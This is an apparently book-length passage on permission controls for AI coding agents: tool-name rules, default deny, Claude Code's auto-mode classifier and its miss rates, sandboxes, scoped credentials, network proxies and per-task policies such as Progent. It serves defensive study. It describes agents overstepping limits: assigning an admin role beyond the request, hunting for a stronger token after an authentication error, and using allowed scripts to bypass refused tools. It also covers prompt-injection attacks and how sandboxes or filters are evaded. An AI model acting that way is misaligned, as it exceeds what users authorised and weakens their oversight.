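How much a checker can find out in advance depends on the kind of condition. For exact conditions, such as whether the text contains a word, it can determine whether two rules conflict. Other conditions use embeddings, which represent texts as points on a sphere with many dimensions, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Such a condition is true for every point within a certain angle of a central point. If the centres are *c*₁ and *c*₂ and the similarity thresholds are *t*₁ and *t*₂, the two regions overlap when:

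angle(*c*₁, *c*₂) < arccos(*t*₁) + arccos(*t*₂)

If both thresholds are 0.8, each region extends about 37 degrees from its centre, so the two regions overlap when their centres are less than about 74 degrees apart. A checker can calculate whether they overlap from the rules and the embedding model, but the overlap may not contain any question that someone would ask.

The rules for a general classifier give no such geometry. Liu and colleagues argue that no check can settle the matter without information about the inputs the classifier will receive. They only sketch a proof, but the practical difficulty is clear, because two categories can look completely separate in the rules while the classifier assigns many real questions to both.

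Agents have the same problem when a classifier follows instructions in ordinary English. Suppose a user writes "let the agent tidy up my drafts" and "ask before anything is lost". Both seem to apply when the agent deletes an old draft. A checker can't determine from the two sentences which one the classifier will follow, so the user has to test the classifier on examples.

The router's language lets an author record such examples as sample questions, each with the route it should take. Liu and colleagues say in one place that the program runs these questions through the live classifiers, but when they describe the implementation, they mention only checks that the questions aren't empty and that the routes exist. The program could find a conflict only by running the questions. Even then, each example tests one question, and the result may change when somebody updates the classifier.

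### Tests that come with a product

In Codex, an ordinary command rule can include examples of commands it should match and commands it should not, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the rules. OpenAI's sample rule has one example of each kind. The two differ mainly in where an option appears, which shows rule authors that the pattern depends on word order.

Codex also has a command for testing a whole rule file. The user enters a command that an agent might request, and Codex reports the strictest decision and every rule that matched. The test accepts several files at once, so a user can check saved approvals together with a project's rules before starting the agent.

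These tests can catch a misspelt pattern or an unexpected combination of rules, but only if the author thinks of the right example. They also compare a pattern with text the author wrote, which may no longer correspond to a real tool. If R2 had `files_delete` as an example of a name it should match, the test would still pass after the maker renamed the tool to `files_remove`. Claude Code's start-up warning about unknown names would not catch the change either.

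A more informative check would be to work out the decision for every tool the agent currently has and compare the results with the previous list. After the renaming, the comparison would show that a denied tool had disappeared and an allowed one had appeared. This works for tool names because there are few of them, but it can't cover every command that `run_script` could receive.

### Finding a rule that is missing

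All these methods can find rules that have no effect or contradict each other, because the evidence is in the list, but a missing rule leaves no evidence there. If the user had never thought about deletion and had written only R1, a checker would find one valid rule and no conflicts.

To find a missing rule, the checker needs a separate statement of what must not happen. FIREMAN accepts a list of forbidden traffic and compares it with the traffic that the firewall lets through:

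accepted ∩ forbidden ≠ ∅ means that a rule is missing or wrong

In one of the three firewalls that Yuan and colleagues tested, the administrator had written a comment that it should block all unroutable addresses, meaning those that no legitimate traffic should come from. The rules blocked three well-known ranges of private addresses but let in traffic from other ranges that nobody was using at the time. FIREMAN found the gap because Yuan and colleagues had given it a published list of unroutable addresses. It also has a built-in list of forbidden traffic, based on the 12 errors from Wool's first survey, so it can detect common omissions without any work by the administrator.

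FIREMAN can also make the opposite comparison. Given a list of traffic that must get through, it reports anything on the list that the firewall blocks. In the running example, the list would include deleting files in the `drafts` folder, which the user originally asked for and R2 prevents.

A checker for tools could use the same formula if somebody gave it a list of what each tool can do. Suppose the user wants no file's contents to be lost without approval. `files_delete`, `files_write` and `run_script` can all cause such a loss, and the gate allows `files_read` and `files_write` without a prompt. `files_write` is in both sets, so the checker would report the gap that R2 leaves.

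The table of effects is difficult to make. Network engineers can use published lists of addresses and risky services, whereas a tool's maker can give it any name and any behaviour. Chen and Lin's tests could fill in the table only for seven file operations on one standard Linux installation. For `run_script`, the only safe entry is that it can do anything the user's account can do. A checker with that entry would correctly flag any rule that allows all scripts, but it couldn't identify which scripts are safe to allow.

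## Refusing whatever is not listed

A rule list doesn't show which deny rules are missing, so many security engineers prefer a gate that refuses every call unless a rule allows it. They call this default deny. The opposite, default permit, runs every call unless a rule forbids it.

In the running example, the user could replace R1 to R4 with two rules that allow `files_read` and `files_write` by their exact names. A default-deny gate would then refuse the other four tools. It would also refuse `files_remove` after the renaming and any tools a server adds later, even if the user has never heard of them.

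### Why a missing allow rule is safer

The standard argument for default deny comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One principle, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Universities still teach it. Levchenko (2017), for example, showed students the original page in *CSE 127*, a computer security course.

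Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that nobody will think carefully about every object in a large system, so it is safer to deny access to the ones that get overlooked. They also pointed out that if an administrator forgets to permit something, somebody soon runs into the refusal, whereas forgetting to forbid something may go unnoticed because normal work continues.

| Mistake in the running example | Result | When the user finds out |
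|---|---|---|
| Forgets to allow `files_read` | The agent can't read files | On the first task |
| Forgets to deny `files_write` | The agent can overwrite anything | After losing a file |
| Allows `files_*` instead of two exact names | The agent can delete files | After losing a file |

The third mistake is possible in an allowlist too. Default deny makes missing rules safe, but an allow rule that is too broad lets through calls it should block without any warning, just as a missing deny rule does.

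Agents also weaken the argument about noticing mistakes. If the user allowed `run_script` but forgot to allow `files_read`, the agent could respond to the refusal by reading the file with a script, and the user might never learn that a rule was missing.

### Listing good things instead of bad ones

Marcus Ranum, who wrote a firewall product in 1994, made the case more bluntly in his 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, which SamT (2010) reposted to a discussion group as *Easy Read*. His list began with default permit, followed by "enumerating badness", or listing known bad things. He recalled that early network managers blocked three risky services and let everything else in. Whenever somebody found a weakness in another service, the managers had to decide whether to block it, preferably before an attacker got in.

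Ranum's main argument against listing bad things is that they far outnumber the good ones, so a list of good things is easier to maintain. He had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer, while a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and hundreds of new threats appeared every month. He also persuaded a client with a banking website to list every correctly formed web address and divert all other requests to a locked-down server, instead of trying to recognise attacks.

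Executives objected that nobody could know every program a large company relies on. Ranum replied that a chief technology officer with no idea what the company's technology was doing couldn't plan for capacity or disasters either. In *Markus Ranum an idealist to a fault*, Miessler had major issues with Ranum's essay but called listing only good things a great idea.

Listing what is allowed works for an agent's six tools, but not for the scripts that one of those tools can run. Ranum could list his programs because he used the same ones every week. A coding agent writes new scripts all day, and there are as many possible harmless scripts as harmful ones, so a list of either kind would never be complete.

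Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also depends on the setting. For firewalls, *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009) recommends blocking all traffic in both directions unless the policy expressly permits it, because networks and applications keep changing. For programs on a computer, *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) recommends allowlists most strongly for high-risk machines. It describes them as more practical where a central team manages machines that always do the same work, and as generally infeasible for home and small-office computers.

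By that standard, default deny suits a customer-service agent with three narrow tools but is a poor fit for a programmer's personal coding agent, because the coding agent's work changes daily and only the programmer maintains its rules.

### What refusing costs

Refusing whatever is not listed also stops useful work. Securosis recommends default deny for firewalls but warns that it breaks things and annoys users, such as an employee whose multiplayer game of Doom needs a blocked port. A contributor to the Firewall Wizards mailing list argued that security also includes keeping a service available, giving the example of a door lock that rejects every key, including the right one, and so is more "secure" than a working lock only in a narrow sense. Ranum had introduced an "Ultimately Secure Firewall" that let no traffic through.

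An allowlist also needs staff to keep it constantly up to date. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that an allowlist may treat an updated program as unknown and block it. Many products reduce this work by letting administrators choose "trusted updaters", whose new files go onto the list automatically. A single rule that allows every tool on an MCP server saves work in the same way, but it also approves tools that nobody has checked.

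Sedgewick and colleagues recommend starting in a monitoring mode, which records what the allowlist would have blocked but lets everything run. An agent's user could similarly record which tools the agent needs for a week of ordinary tasks before turning on refusals. This would reduce the number of stopped tasks, but the list would provide no protection during that week.

Refusing a call isn't always safe either. In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci argues that Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking about access to information. If a computer refuses to show somebody a file, that person is no worse off. But software now also controls physical things, and there a refusal can leave something dangerous running. For example, he describes the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash in terms of permissions, saying that the pilots tried to override the software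 that was pushing the plane's nose down and it denied them control.

Most agents change things in several steps. Suppose a user has allowed an agent to pause a backup but forgot to allow the tool that resumes it. The agent pauses the backup and moves some files, but default deny then stops it from resuming the backup. Refusing both calls would have been safer. Whoever writes an allowlist therefore needs to consider whole tasks, including the calls that undo or finish a change.

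### Broad allow entries

People often respond to refusals and prompts by allowing far more than they need. In a mailing-list discussion between Kulawiec and other network operators, one participant wrote that many real firewalls deny unlisted incoming traffic but accept all outgoing traffic, because this is easier to use and maintain. The participant added that permitting only necessary traffic requires a firm definition of "necessary".

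Claude Code users behave similarly. The broad shell rules that Anthropic counted in June 2026 were becoming more common, their share growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. By then, 62% of users had turned permission prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command at least once, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Anthropic reports that one customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

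A small change to an allow rule can greatly expand what it allows. In Claude Code, a rule that names a program and a subcommand (the word that selects what the program does) allows only that kind of operation. If a wildcard replaces the subcommand, the rule allows every operation the program offers. Anthropic also warns that some development tools run whatever command follows their own name, so a broad allow rule for one of these tools allows any command at all, even though the user may think it covers only one familiar program.

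Sedgewick and colleagues say that a file name is too general to use on its own in an allowlist, because an attacker can give a malicious file the name of an approved one. They prefer to combine the publisher's digital signature with a fingerprint of the file. Even perfect identification wouldn't be enough, because advanced attackers often use legitimate tools, as SecurityWeek notes in an article about allowlisting. The allowlist correctly identifies such a tool and lets it run.

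### Allowing `run_script`

Suppose the user in the running example has a default-deny gate with three allow rules: `files_read`, `files_write` in the `drafts` folder, and `run_script`. The user added the third so the agent could run a script to convert some drafts to another format. If the files are on the user's own computer and nothing else limits scripts, the agent can use a script to do most of what the gate refuses.

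| What the gate refuses | What an allowed script can do |
|---|---|
| `files_delete` | Delete any file that the user's account can delete |
| `files_write` outside `drafts` | Change any file that the account can change |
| `web_fetch` | Request any page that the computer can reach |
| `mail_send` | Send mail, if the computer has a mail account set up |

In practice, the settings might still block only mail, and only on some computers. They look stricter than that because they contain just three allow rules and deny everything else by default.

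The user could instead allow one conversion script, ideally identified by a fingerprint of its contents. That works for a task the agent repeats, but if the agent has to write a new script for each task, the gate will refuse every one until the user approves it. According to Sedgewick and colleagues, some allowlisting products for ordinary computers can permit or block only a whole class of scripts, usually by blocking the program that runs them.

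### Traffic that moved to the open ports

Something similar happened with network firewalls. When administrators closed most ports, they usually left the web's ports open because employees needed websites. Developers who wanted their programs to work inside those networks started sending other kinds of traffic through those ports. RFC 3205, published in 2002 by the body responsible for internet standards, lists getting through firewalls among the reasons people gave for building new services on the web's protocol. It advises that substantially new services use their own ports, but many services still use the web's.

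The firewall rule "allow web traffic" stayed the same, but it came to let through chat, file transfers and remote control as well as web pages. In 2009, Scarfone and Hoffman wrote that threats had gradually moved into the contents of application traffic, making firewalls generally less effective. They added that a firewall can't properly handle traffic it can't interpret, such as encrypted messages or one protocol wrapped inside another. Calls to remote MCP servers also travel as web requests, so a firewall that checks only ports treats a call to `files_read` the same as a call to `files_delete`.

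Closing the other ports was still worthwhile, and Scarfone and Hoffman say firewalls remain necessary against the threats they can detect. Refusing `files_delete` likewise stops simple mistakes even if `run_script` is allowed. But developers took years to move their services to the web's ports, whereas an agent can write a script seconds after a refusal, without anyone planning it.

### Asking a person

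A gate can also refer unlisted calls to a person for a decision. The idea is old. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that introduces human judgment before access, to discourage abuse. Sedgewick and colleagues list three ways to handle a program that is on neither list: block it, let it run, or ask the user.

People who doubt that prompts work often cite the figure that users approve 93% of them. It appears in half a sentence about Claude Code in Anthropic's March 2026 article on auto mode, which doesn't give the number of users, the period or the kinds of request. In August, Anthropic reported a newer figure of 97% for the same product, also without explaining how it measured this.

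Neither figure shows how many dangerous requests people approve. Suppose a share *d* of requests is dangerous, and people approve a share *g* of the harmless requests and a share *b* of the dangerous ones. Then:

approval rate = (1 − *d*) × *g* + *d* × *b*

If one request in a hundred is dangerous and people approve 98% of the harmless ones, their overall approval rate is 97.0% when they refuse every dangerous request and 98.0% when they approve them all. A rate of 97% could therefore come from careful people or from people who click without reading.

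Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that the same users do read some things closely. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

A study can only measure whether people catch dangerous requests if it shows them requests known to be dangerous. Anthropic's study with paid testers did this, so the testers' 13.6% refusal rate is much better evidence of a problem than either approval rate.

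### A classifier in place of the person

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier takes over most of these decisions. According to the March article, Claude Code runs read-only tools and makes edits inside the project folder without sending them to the classifier. The user's narrow allow rules still apply. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

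The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving a dangerous call, and the results because they may contain injected instructions. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags a call, it examines the same material again and reasons before deciding.

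The classifier applies a form of default deny based on what the user asked for, not on the names of tools. Its instructions are to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, somebody asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the call because the role went far beyond the request. A rule that allowed the role-assignment tool by name would have let it through.

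The March article gives these error rates:

| Test | Quick check alone | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, among 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous calls missed, among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous calls missed, among 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also approves some dangerous calls that the quick check had flagged. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary use, but also the least certain. It is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

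In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is much better than having no checks, but arguably worse than careful human review of every action.

The August study compared the classifier with people who were probably less careful than that. Anthropic ran the classifier on the same dangerous commands that the testers saw. The published totals give this breakdown:

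| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943, only six more. The classifier's rate also stayed the same in long sessions, while the testers' rate fell. These commands were clearly dangerous, though, so the result may not hold for actions that look like reasonable ways to finish a task.

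Two outside groups tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones so that Anthropic could strengthen the classifier. It then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

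Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, a similar mode in OpenAI's Codex. The Claude result is weak evidence about Anthropic's classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models even with permission prompts off and no extra safeguards. The Codex result is better evidence about automatic review, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded when GPT-5.6 Sol had full access. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

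Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study, because the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work and another model judged the harm. All these figures come from Anthropic or from tests it arranged. They support replacing an inattentive person with a classifier, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

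### The three defaults with and without a person

Which default is best also depends on whether anybody is there when the agent makes an unlisted call.

| Default | Somebody is present | Nobody is present |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The call runs, and the person may notice the result | The call runs |
| Ask | The call waits, and the person nearly always approves it | The product has to approve the call, refuse it or stop |
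| Deny | The person learns of the refusal and can add a rule | The task may fail, or the agent may find another route |

Refusing an unlisted call is least disruptive when somebody is present to fix the list, but products can then ask that person for approval instead, and they tend to. When nobody is present, a refusal may waste a whole night's work, but nobody can stop a dangerous call either. Auto mode avoids some of the waste by returning the refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks in an unattended run, Claude Code ends the process because it has nobody to ask.

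Current products differ widely in how they treat a call that the user's own rules don't cover:

| Product and setting | What happens to the call |
|---|---|
| OpenCode, starting rules | Runs, apart from a few sensitive file reads |
| Microsoft's SRE Agent | Runs, unless another setting requires approval |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing files or running commands, and refuses if nobody is present |
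| Claude Code, Manual mode | Asks before most shell commands and file changes |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Goes to the classifier, unless it is routine |
| Cursor, recommended mode | Runs in a sandbox if possible, otherwise goes to a classifier |
| Docker, restricted mode | Refuses, if the software can't tell whether the call is safe |
| Claude Agent SDK, default mode | Refuses a call that needs approval, unless the developer's program approves it |

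In August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become a default. Enterprise customers and developers using the API still had to opt in at that point, but the company planned to make it the default for them too.

Developers can easily mistake a list of allow rules for default deny. In the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, Anthropic explains that the `allowed_tools` setting only approves the listed tools in advance. Whether other tools can run depends on the permission mode the developer has chosen. In the mode that bypasses prompts, an agent whose list contains only the file-reading tool can still edit files and run shell commands.

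For a locked-down agent, Anthropic recommends a mode called `dontAsk`, which refuses every call that would otherwise ask the user for permission. The agent can still read files in its working folder, run shell commands that Claude Code recognises as read-only, and start helper agents, even if the developer hasn't listed those tools. To remove one of these built-in tools, the developer has to write a deny rule for it.

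## Limits that do not depend on the tool's name

A default-deny gate still filters tools by name, so a user who allows `run_script` lets scripts do most of what the gate blocks. Other controls limit which files a call can change, which accounts it can use and which computers it can contact.

Suppose the running example has its original rules, R1 to R4, and the maker of the files server has renamed `files_delete` to `files_remove`. R1 now lets the agent delete any file without a prompt. The user wants the agent to delete old drafts in the `drafts` folder, but not a finished report in another folder.

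### A sandbox for files

A program has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to write to a file or delete it, and the kernel can refuse. A sandbox makes the kernel apply extra limits to a process (a running program) and to every process it starts.

Suppose the whole agent, including the files server, runs in a sandbox that permits changes only in `drafts`. If the agent calls `files_remove` on the report, the gate allows the call, but the kernel blocks the server's attempt to delete the file and the tool returns an error. The same call on an old draft succeeds. The same limits apply to a script, whatever language it uses and whatever other programs it starts. The user doesn't need to list the dozens of commands that can delete a file, and gets the exception for `drafts` that a deny-first gate couldn't provide.

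Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, a system should check every access to every object. The kernel can do this for files because every program has to go through it to reach them. A name filter checks only the model's calls to its tools. It checks a call to `run_script` once, and the script may then open a thousand files without further checks by the filter.

The kernel also checks the file itself, while a path is only another name for it. A file in `drafts` can be a link to the report, and a rule that compares only the text of the path would let the agent change the report through the link. The kernel follows the link before it applies the sandbox's limits. In a similar example from UT Austin's course slides, a path inside a permitted folder leads to payroll records outside it.

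A sandbox doesn't distinguish useful deletions from harmful ones, so a script could still delete every draft. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation recommends keeping work under version control and saving versions often, which lets the user restore a lost file.

Reading needs separate limits because sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords. A script could print `salaries.txt` into the conversation, and the agent could then email the figures with `mail_send`, which the script's sandbox does not control.

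### What the sandbox has to cover

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic, MCP servers on the user's machine run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. If the files server runs on the user's machine, the renamed tool can still delete the report.

| What the sandbox covers | `files_remove` on the report | A script that deletes the report |
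|---|---|---|
| Nothing | deletes it | deletes it, if the user approves the script |
| Shell commands only | deletes it | fails |
| The whole agent and its local servers | fails | fails |

Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that users get the protection in the last row by running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, tested how much such choices matter. He built ZTAC, a system in which the agent's process can't open project files, start programs or use the network directly. The process has to send each request to a second program, the broker. The broker works out which file, program or address the request would really reach, decides whether to permit that, and checks again when it acts. Any program the broker starts runs in a sandbox with the same path rules. If a person approves a request,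 the approval works once, and only for the file that the person reviewed.

Commey ran 74 scripted attacks, on the assumption that an attacker already controlled the agent completely.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| Allowlist of tools and commands | 66 |
| The same allowlist, with a sandbox for commands | 56 |
| ZTAC's broker, without a sandbox around the agent | 12 |
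| Full ZTAC | 2 |

The last two rows are good evidence for complete mediation. The broker applied the same rules in both cases, but without the sandbox the agent's process could bypass the broker. All ten attacks that did this succeeded, while none succeeded with the sandbox in place.

The comparison with allowlists is less fair. Commey modelled those two setups on existing products but left out their approval prompts. ZTAC, however, held 14 attacks for a person to review. If that person approved requests as readily as Claude Code's users do, many of the 14 would probably succeed. Commey also designed both the attacks and the system that had to stop them.

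ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows. One operation it couldn't complete was a script starting another program, which is common in coding work. Commey found eight flaws in his own system while building and reviewing it. Seven came from treating a name as the thing it referred to, the mistake he had designed the system to prevent.

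### Codex and Claude Code

UT Austin's slides distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask. Codex has a setting for each. The sandbox mode determines where commands can write and whether they can use the network, and the approval policy determines when Codex asks before going further. A user can turn off all prompts and keep the sandbox.

Claude Code also offers both kinds of control, but a new user starts with only the permission system. The two products' defaults differ accordingly.

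| | Codex on the user's machine | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | on | off until the user turns it on |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | the active workspace | the working folder and a temporary folder |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | off | only to approved hosts |
| Effect of an allow rule for a command | it can run outside the sandbox without a prompt | it runs without a prompt, even if Claude retries it outside the sandbox |

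OpenAI's current documentation confirms Codex's defaults for write and network access. Codex recommends a stricter, read-only mode in folders without version control.

In Claude Code, turning the sandbox on doesn't guarantee that every command runs inside it. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required program is missing or if it is running on Windows outside a Linux environment. When a command fails in the sandbox, the model may try to run it again outside. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user to approve the retry, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves it. Claude Code has settings that prevent both the fallback at start-up and the retry.

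Both products therefore use rules about a command's text to decide whether it may run outside the sandbox. A pattern that is too broad can do more damage here than in an ordinary allowlist, because the commands it matches run without the sandbox that would have limited the harm.

### Credentials with fewer rights

A sandbox on the user's computer can't control what a remote service does with a request. Suppose the files are in an online storage account and the storage company runs the files server. The agent's program connects with a credential, such as a token (a secret string that the service accepts as proof of permission). If the token permits reading and adding files but not deleting them, the service refuses the deletion when the agent calls `files_remove`, and would do the same if the tool had another name.

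A script that uses the same limited token gets the same refusal, but it might find a more powerful token elsewhere on the computer. One of Anthropic's agents began looking for one after an authentication error. A limited credential is therefore useful only if the agent can't reach a stronger one.

Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code can replace a secret with a placeholder. A sandboxed command sends the placeholder in its request, and a program outside the sandbox substitutes the real value if the destination is on the user's list. The command can use the credential at that destination without having a copy to send elsewhere. The user has to name each credential to protect, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials.

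Credentials often can't express everything the user wanted. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The written policy records both the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. If the agent writes to Bob, the mail service accepts the credential, correctly, and sends the message. To preserve the user's limits, the system has to satisfy this condition:

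effects that the controls allow ⊆ effects that the policy permits

The message to Bob belongs to the first set but not the second. The storage account could have the same problem. If the company offers only "read" and "write" permissions, a token that lets the agent save a draft may also let it empty the report.

Some newer systems issue tokens from which an agent can remove permissions before passing them to a helper. Cryptography prevents the helper from restoring those permissions. Even so, cancelling a token doesn't cancel a request that the service has already received or recall a message that somebody has read.

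### A list of permitted destinations

A network proxy is a program that forwards connections for other programs and can refuse some of them. With Claude Code's sandbox on, shell commands have no direct route to the network, so they have to use a proxy that checks each destination against a list of allowed hosts, which starts empty. In Manual mode, the user gets a prompt when a command tries to reach a new host. A stricter setting refuses every unlisted host without asking.

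In the running example, the proxy stops a script the user has approved from sending `salaries.txt` to an unlisted host, whatever program the script uses. It can't stop `files_remove` from deleting files on the user's own disk, because that doesn't use the network. If the files are in online storage and the tool's traffic goes through the proxy, the proxy can block the whole storage service. But it can't allow reading and block deletion, because both are encrypted requests to the same host.

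File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent without network limits could send out the keys that log the user into other computers, and that one without file limits could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

A permitted destination can still receive the wrong data. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak, since anybody can open an account there. By default, the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Inspecting it wouldn't always help. ZTAC's broker searched outgoing requests for secrets, but the two attacks that got past it sent a secret to a permitted address in a form that the search didn't recognise. Labels that follow data from one call to the next could catch some of these cases, if the labels were correct.

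The proxy also relies on a name, the hostname that the program gives it, and Anthropic says code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach hosts that aren't on the allowed list. That list doesn't apply to Claude Code's own web-fetching tool, which follows separate permission rules.

### Rules on arguments, written for each task

The controls described so far usually stay the same from one task to the next, so a user who asks an agent to clear out old drafts on Monday and write to a supplier on Tuesday needs permissions broad enough for both. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a new policy for each request.

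A Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For the drafts, the policy could allow `files_read` and `files_remove` only when the path is in `drafts`. Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule matches. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have changed.

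These rules still use tool names, but renaming a tool does less harm. If a policy left over from last month mentioned only `files_delete`, Progent would block `files_remove` and the task would fail. A policy written today would use the new name. Under either policy, the agent couldn't delete the report by giving its path to `files_remove`. The policy would also leave out `run_script`, because clearing out drafts doesn't require it. If a task did need scripts, the policy would have to check the text of a whole program, and conditions on that text would have the same gaps as any other rule about commands. A condition on a path can also treat a link as if it were the file it leads to, so Progent doesn't replace a sandbox.

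Sometimes the agent can't know at the start which tools it needs. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. Alice wants a summary of recent messages posted to the user's Slack account, so the policy model proposes adding tools to read mail, look up the account and post. After the agent finds the account name, the policy model proposes limiting posts to that one recipient. One of the recent messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule for sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

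Progent treats proposals that add permissions differently from those that remove them. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If P limits `files_remove` to `drafts/old` and P′ extends it to all of `drafts`, the solver could find a call that deletes `drafts/today.txt`, and Progent would require approval. Limiting Slack posts to one recipient allows no new calls, so it doesn't need approval. An attacker who deceives the policy model therefore can't add a permission unless a person or a setting approves it.

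Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks also used to test FIDES. They used GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| A policy written once, from the user's request | 2.5% |
| An updated policy, with every addition approved automatically | 1.0% |
| An updated policy, with a careful person reviewing it | 0% |

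The 1.0% result is encouraging because it doesn't depend on an attentive user, but it is little evidence of how well the solver works. Every addition was approved automatically, so the solver's check couldn't stop anything. The protection came from the policy model, which wrote sensible rules and mostly ignored the attackers' instructions. In the last row, the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never permit unrestricted payments or a malicious recipient. Real users are less reliable, though Progent would ask them less often, since only 6% of updates added permissions.

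The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Shi and colleagues also tested a filter that picks the tools a task needs and hides the rest, without looking at arguments. Because this filter can only allow or hide a whole tool, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks than with Progent.

On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the remaining failures, the policy model permitted attack tools because their names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules based on extra knowledge of the tools stopped every attack.

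The benefit is smaller for models that already resist prompt injection. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%, and newer models probably start lower. The researchers also excluded two attacks that steered the agent towards a different but genuine hotel, because no permission rule can stop an agent from making a bad choice among permitted ones. A user may still care about such choices.

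Later systems use information about a call other than the tool's name. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, which checks where a sensitive argument came from and whether the agent has stayed within a budget. AC4A translates each call into the permissions it needs on particular resources. A rule could then cover deleting the report, whichever tool does it. The translation depends on code from the application's maker, who would have to handle `files_remove` correctly.

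### Mistakes in the limits themselves

People set most of these limits, and they make some of the same mistakes as with lists of names. A user whose build fails in the sandbox may let the agent write to the entire home folder, which also contains the finished report. In Claude Code, the user can exempt a command from the sandbox, which gives that command the user's full access. Anthropic advises adding one folder or host where that is enough, but exempting the command is a quicker way to stop an error.

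Even when a company requires the sandbox, developers can allow more folders and hosts unless an administrator locks those lists. A project downloaded from a stranger may also loosen some limits through its own Claude Code sandbox settings, although an administrator can prevent this.

A policy that a model writes for each task saves people this work, but its mistakes can be harder to notice. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on the policies being correct and complete, and that an attacker's text in a tool's result may lead an update to relax them. The solver addresses the second problem only if somebody reviews the additions. It can't address the first, because it compares a new policy with the old one and has no independent record of what the user wanted. If the initial policy lets the agent delete files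 in every folder, later policies can allow the same without approval.

A policy can also grant exactly the permissions an agent's plan needs even though the plan is a poor one. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare the same report. One processes approved records on the user's computer, and the other collects more records and sends them to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission the agent requests, but the task doesn't. They suggest looking first for a plan that works with the permissions the agent already has, and asking for more only if there isn't one.

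### What name rules are still good for

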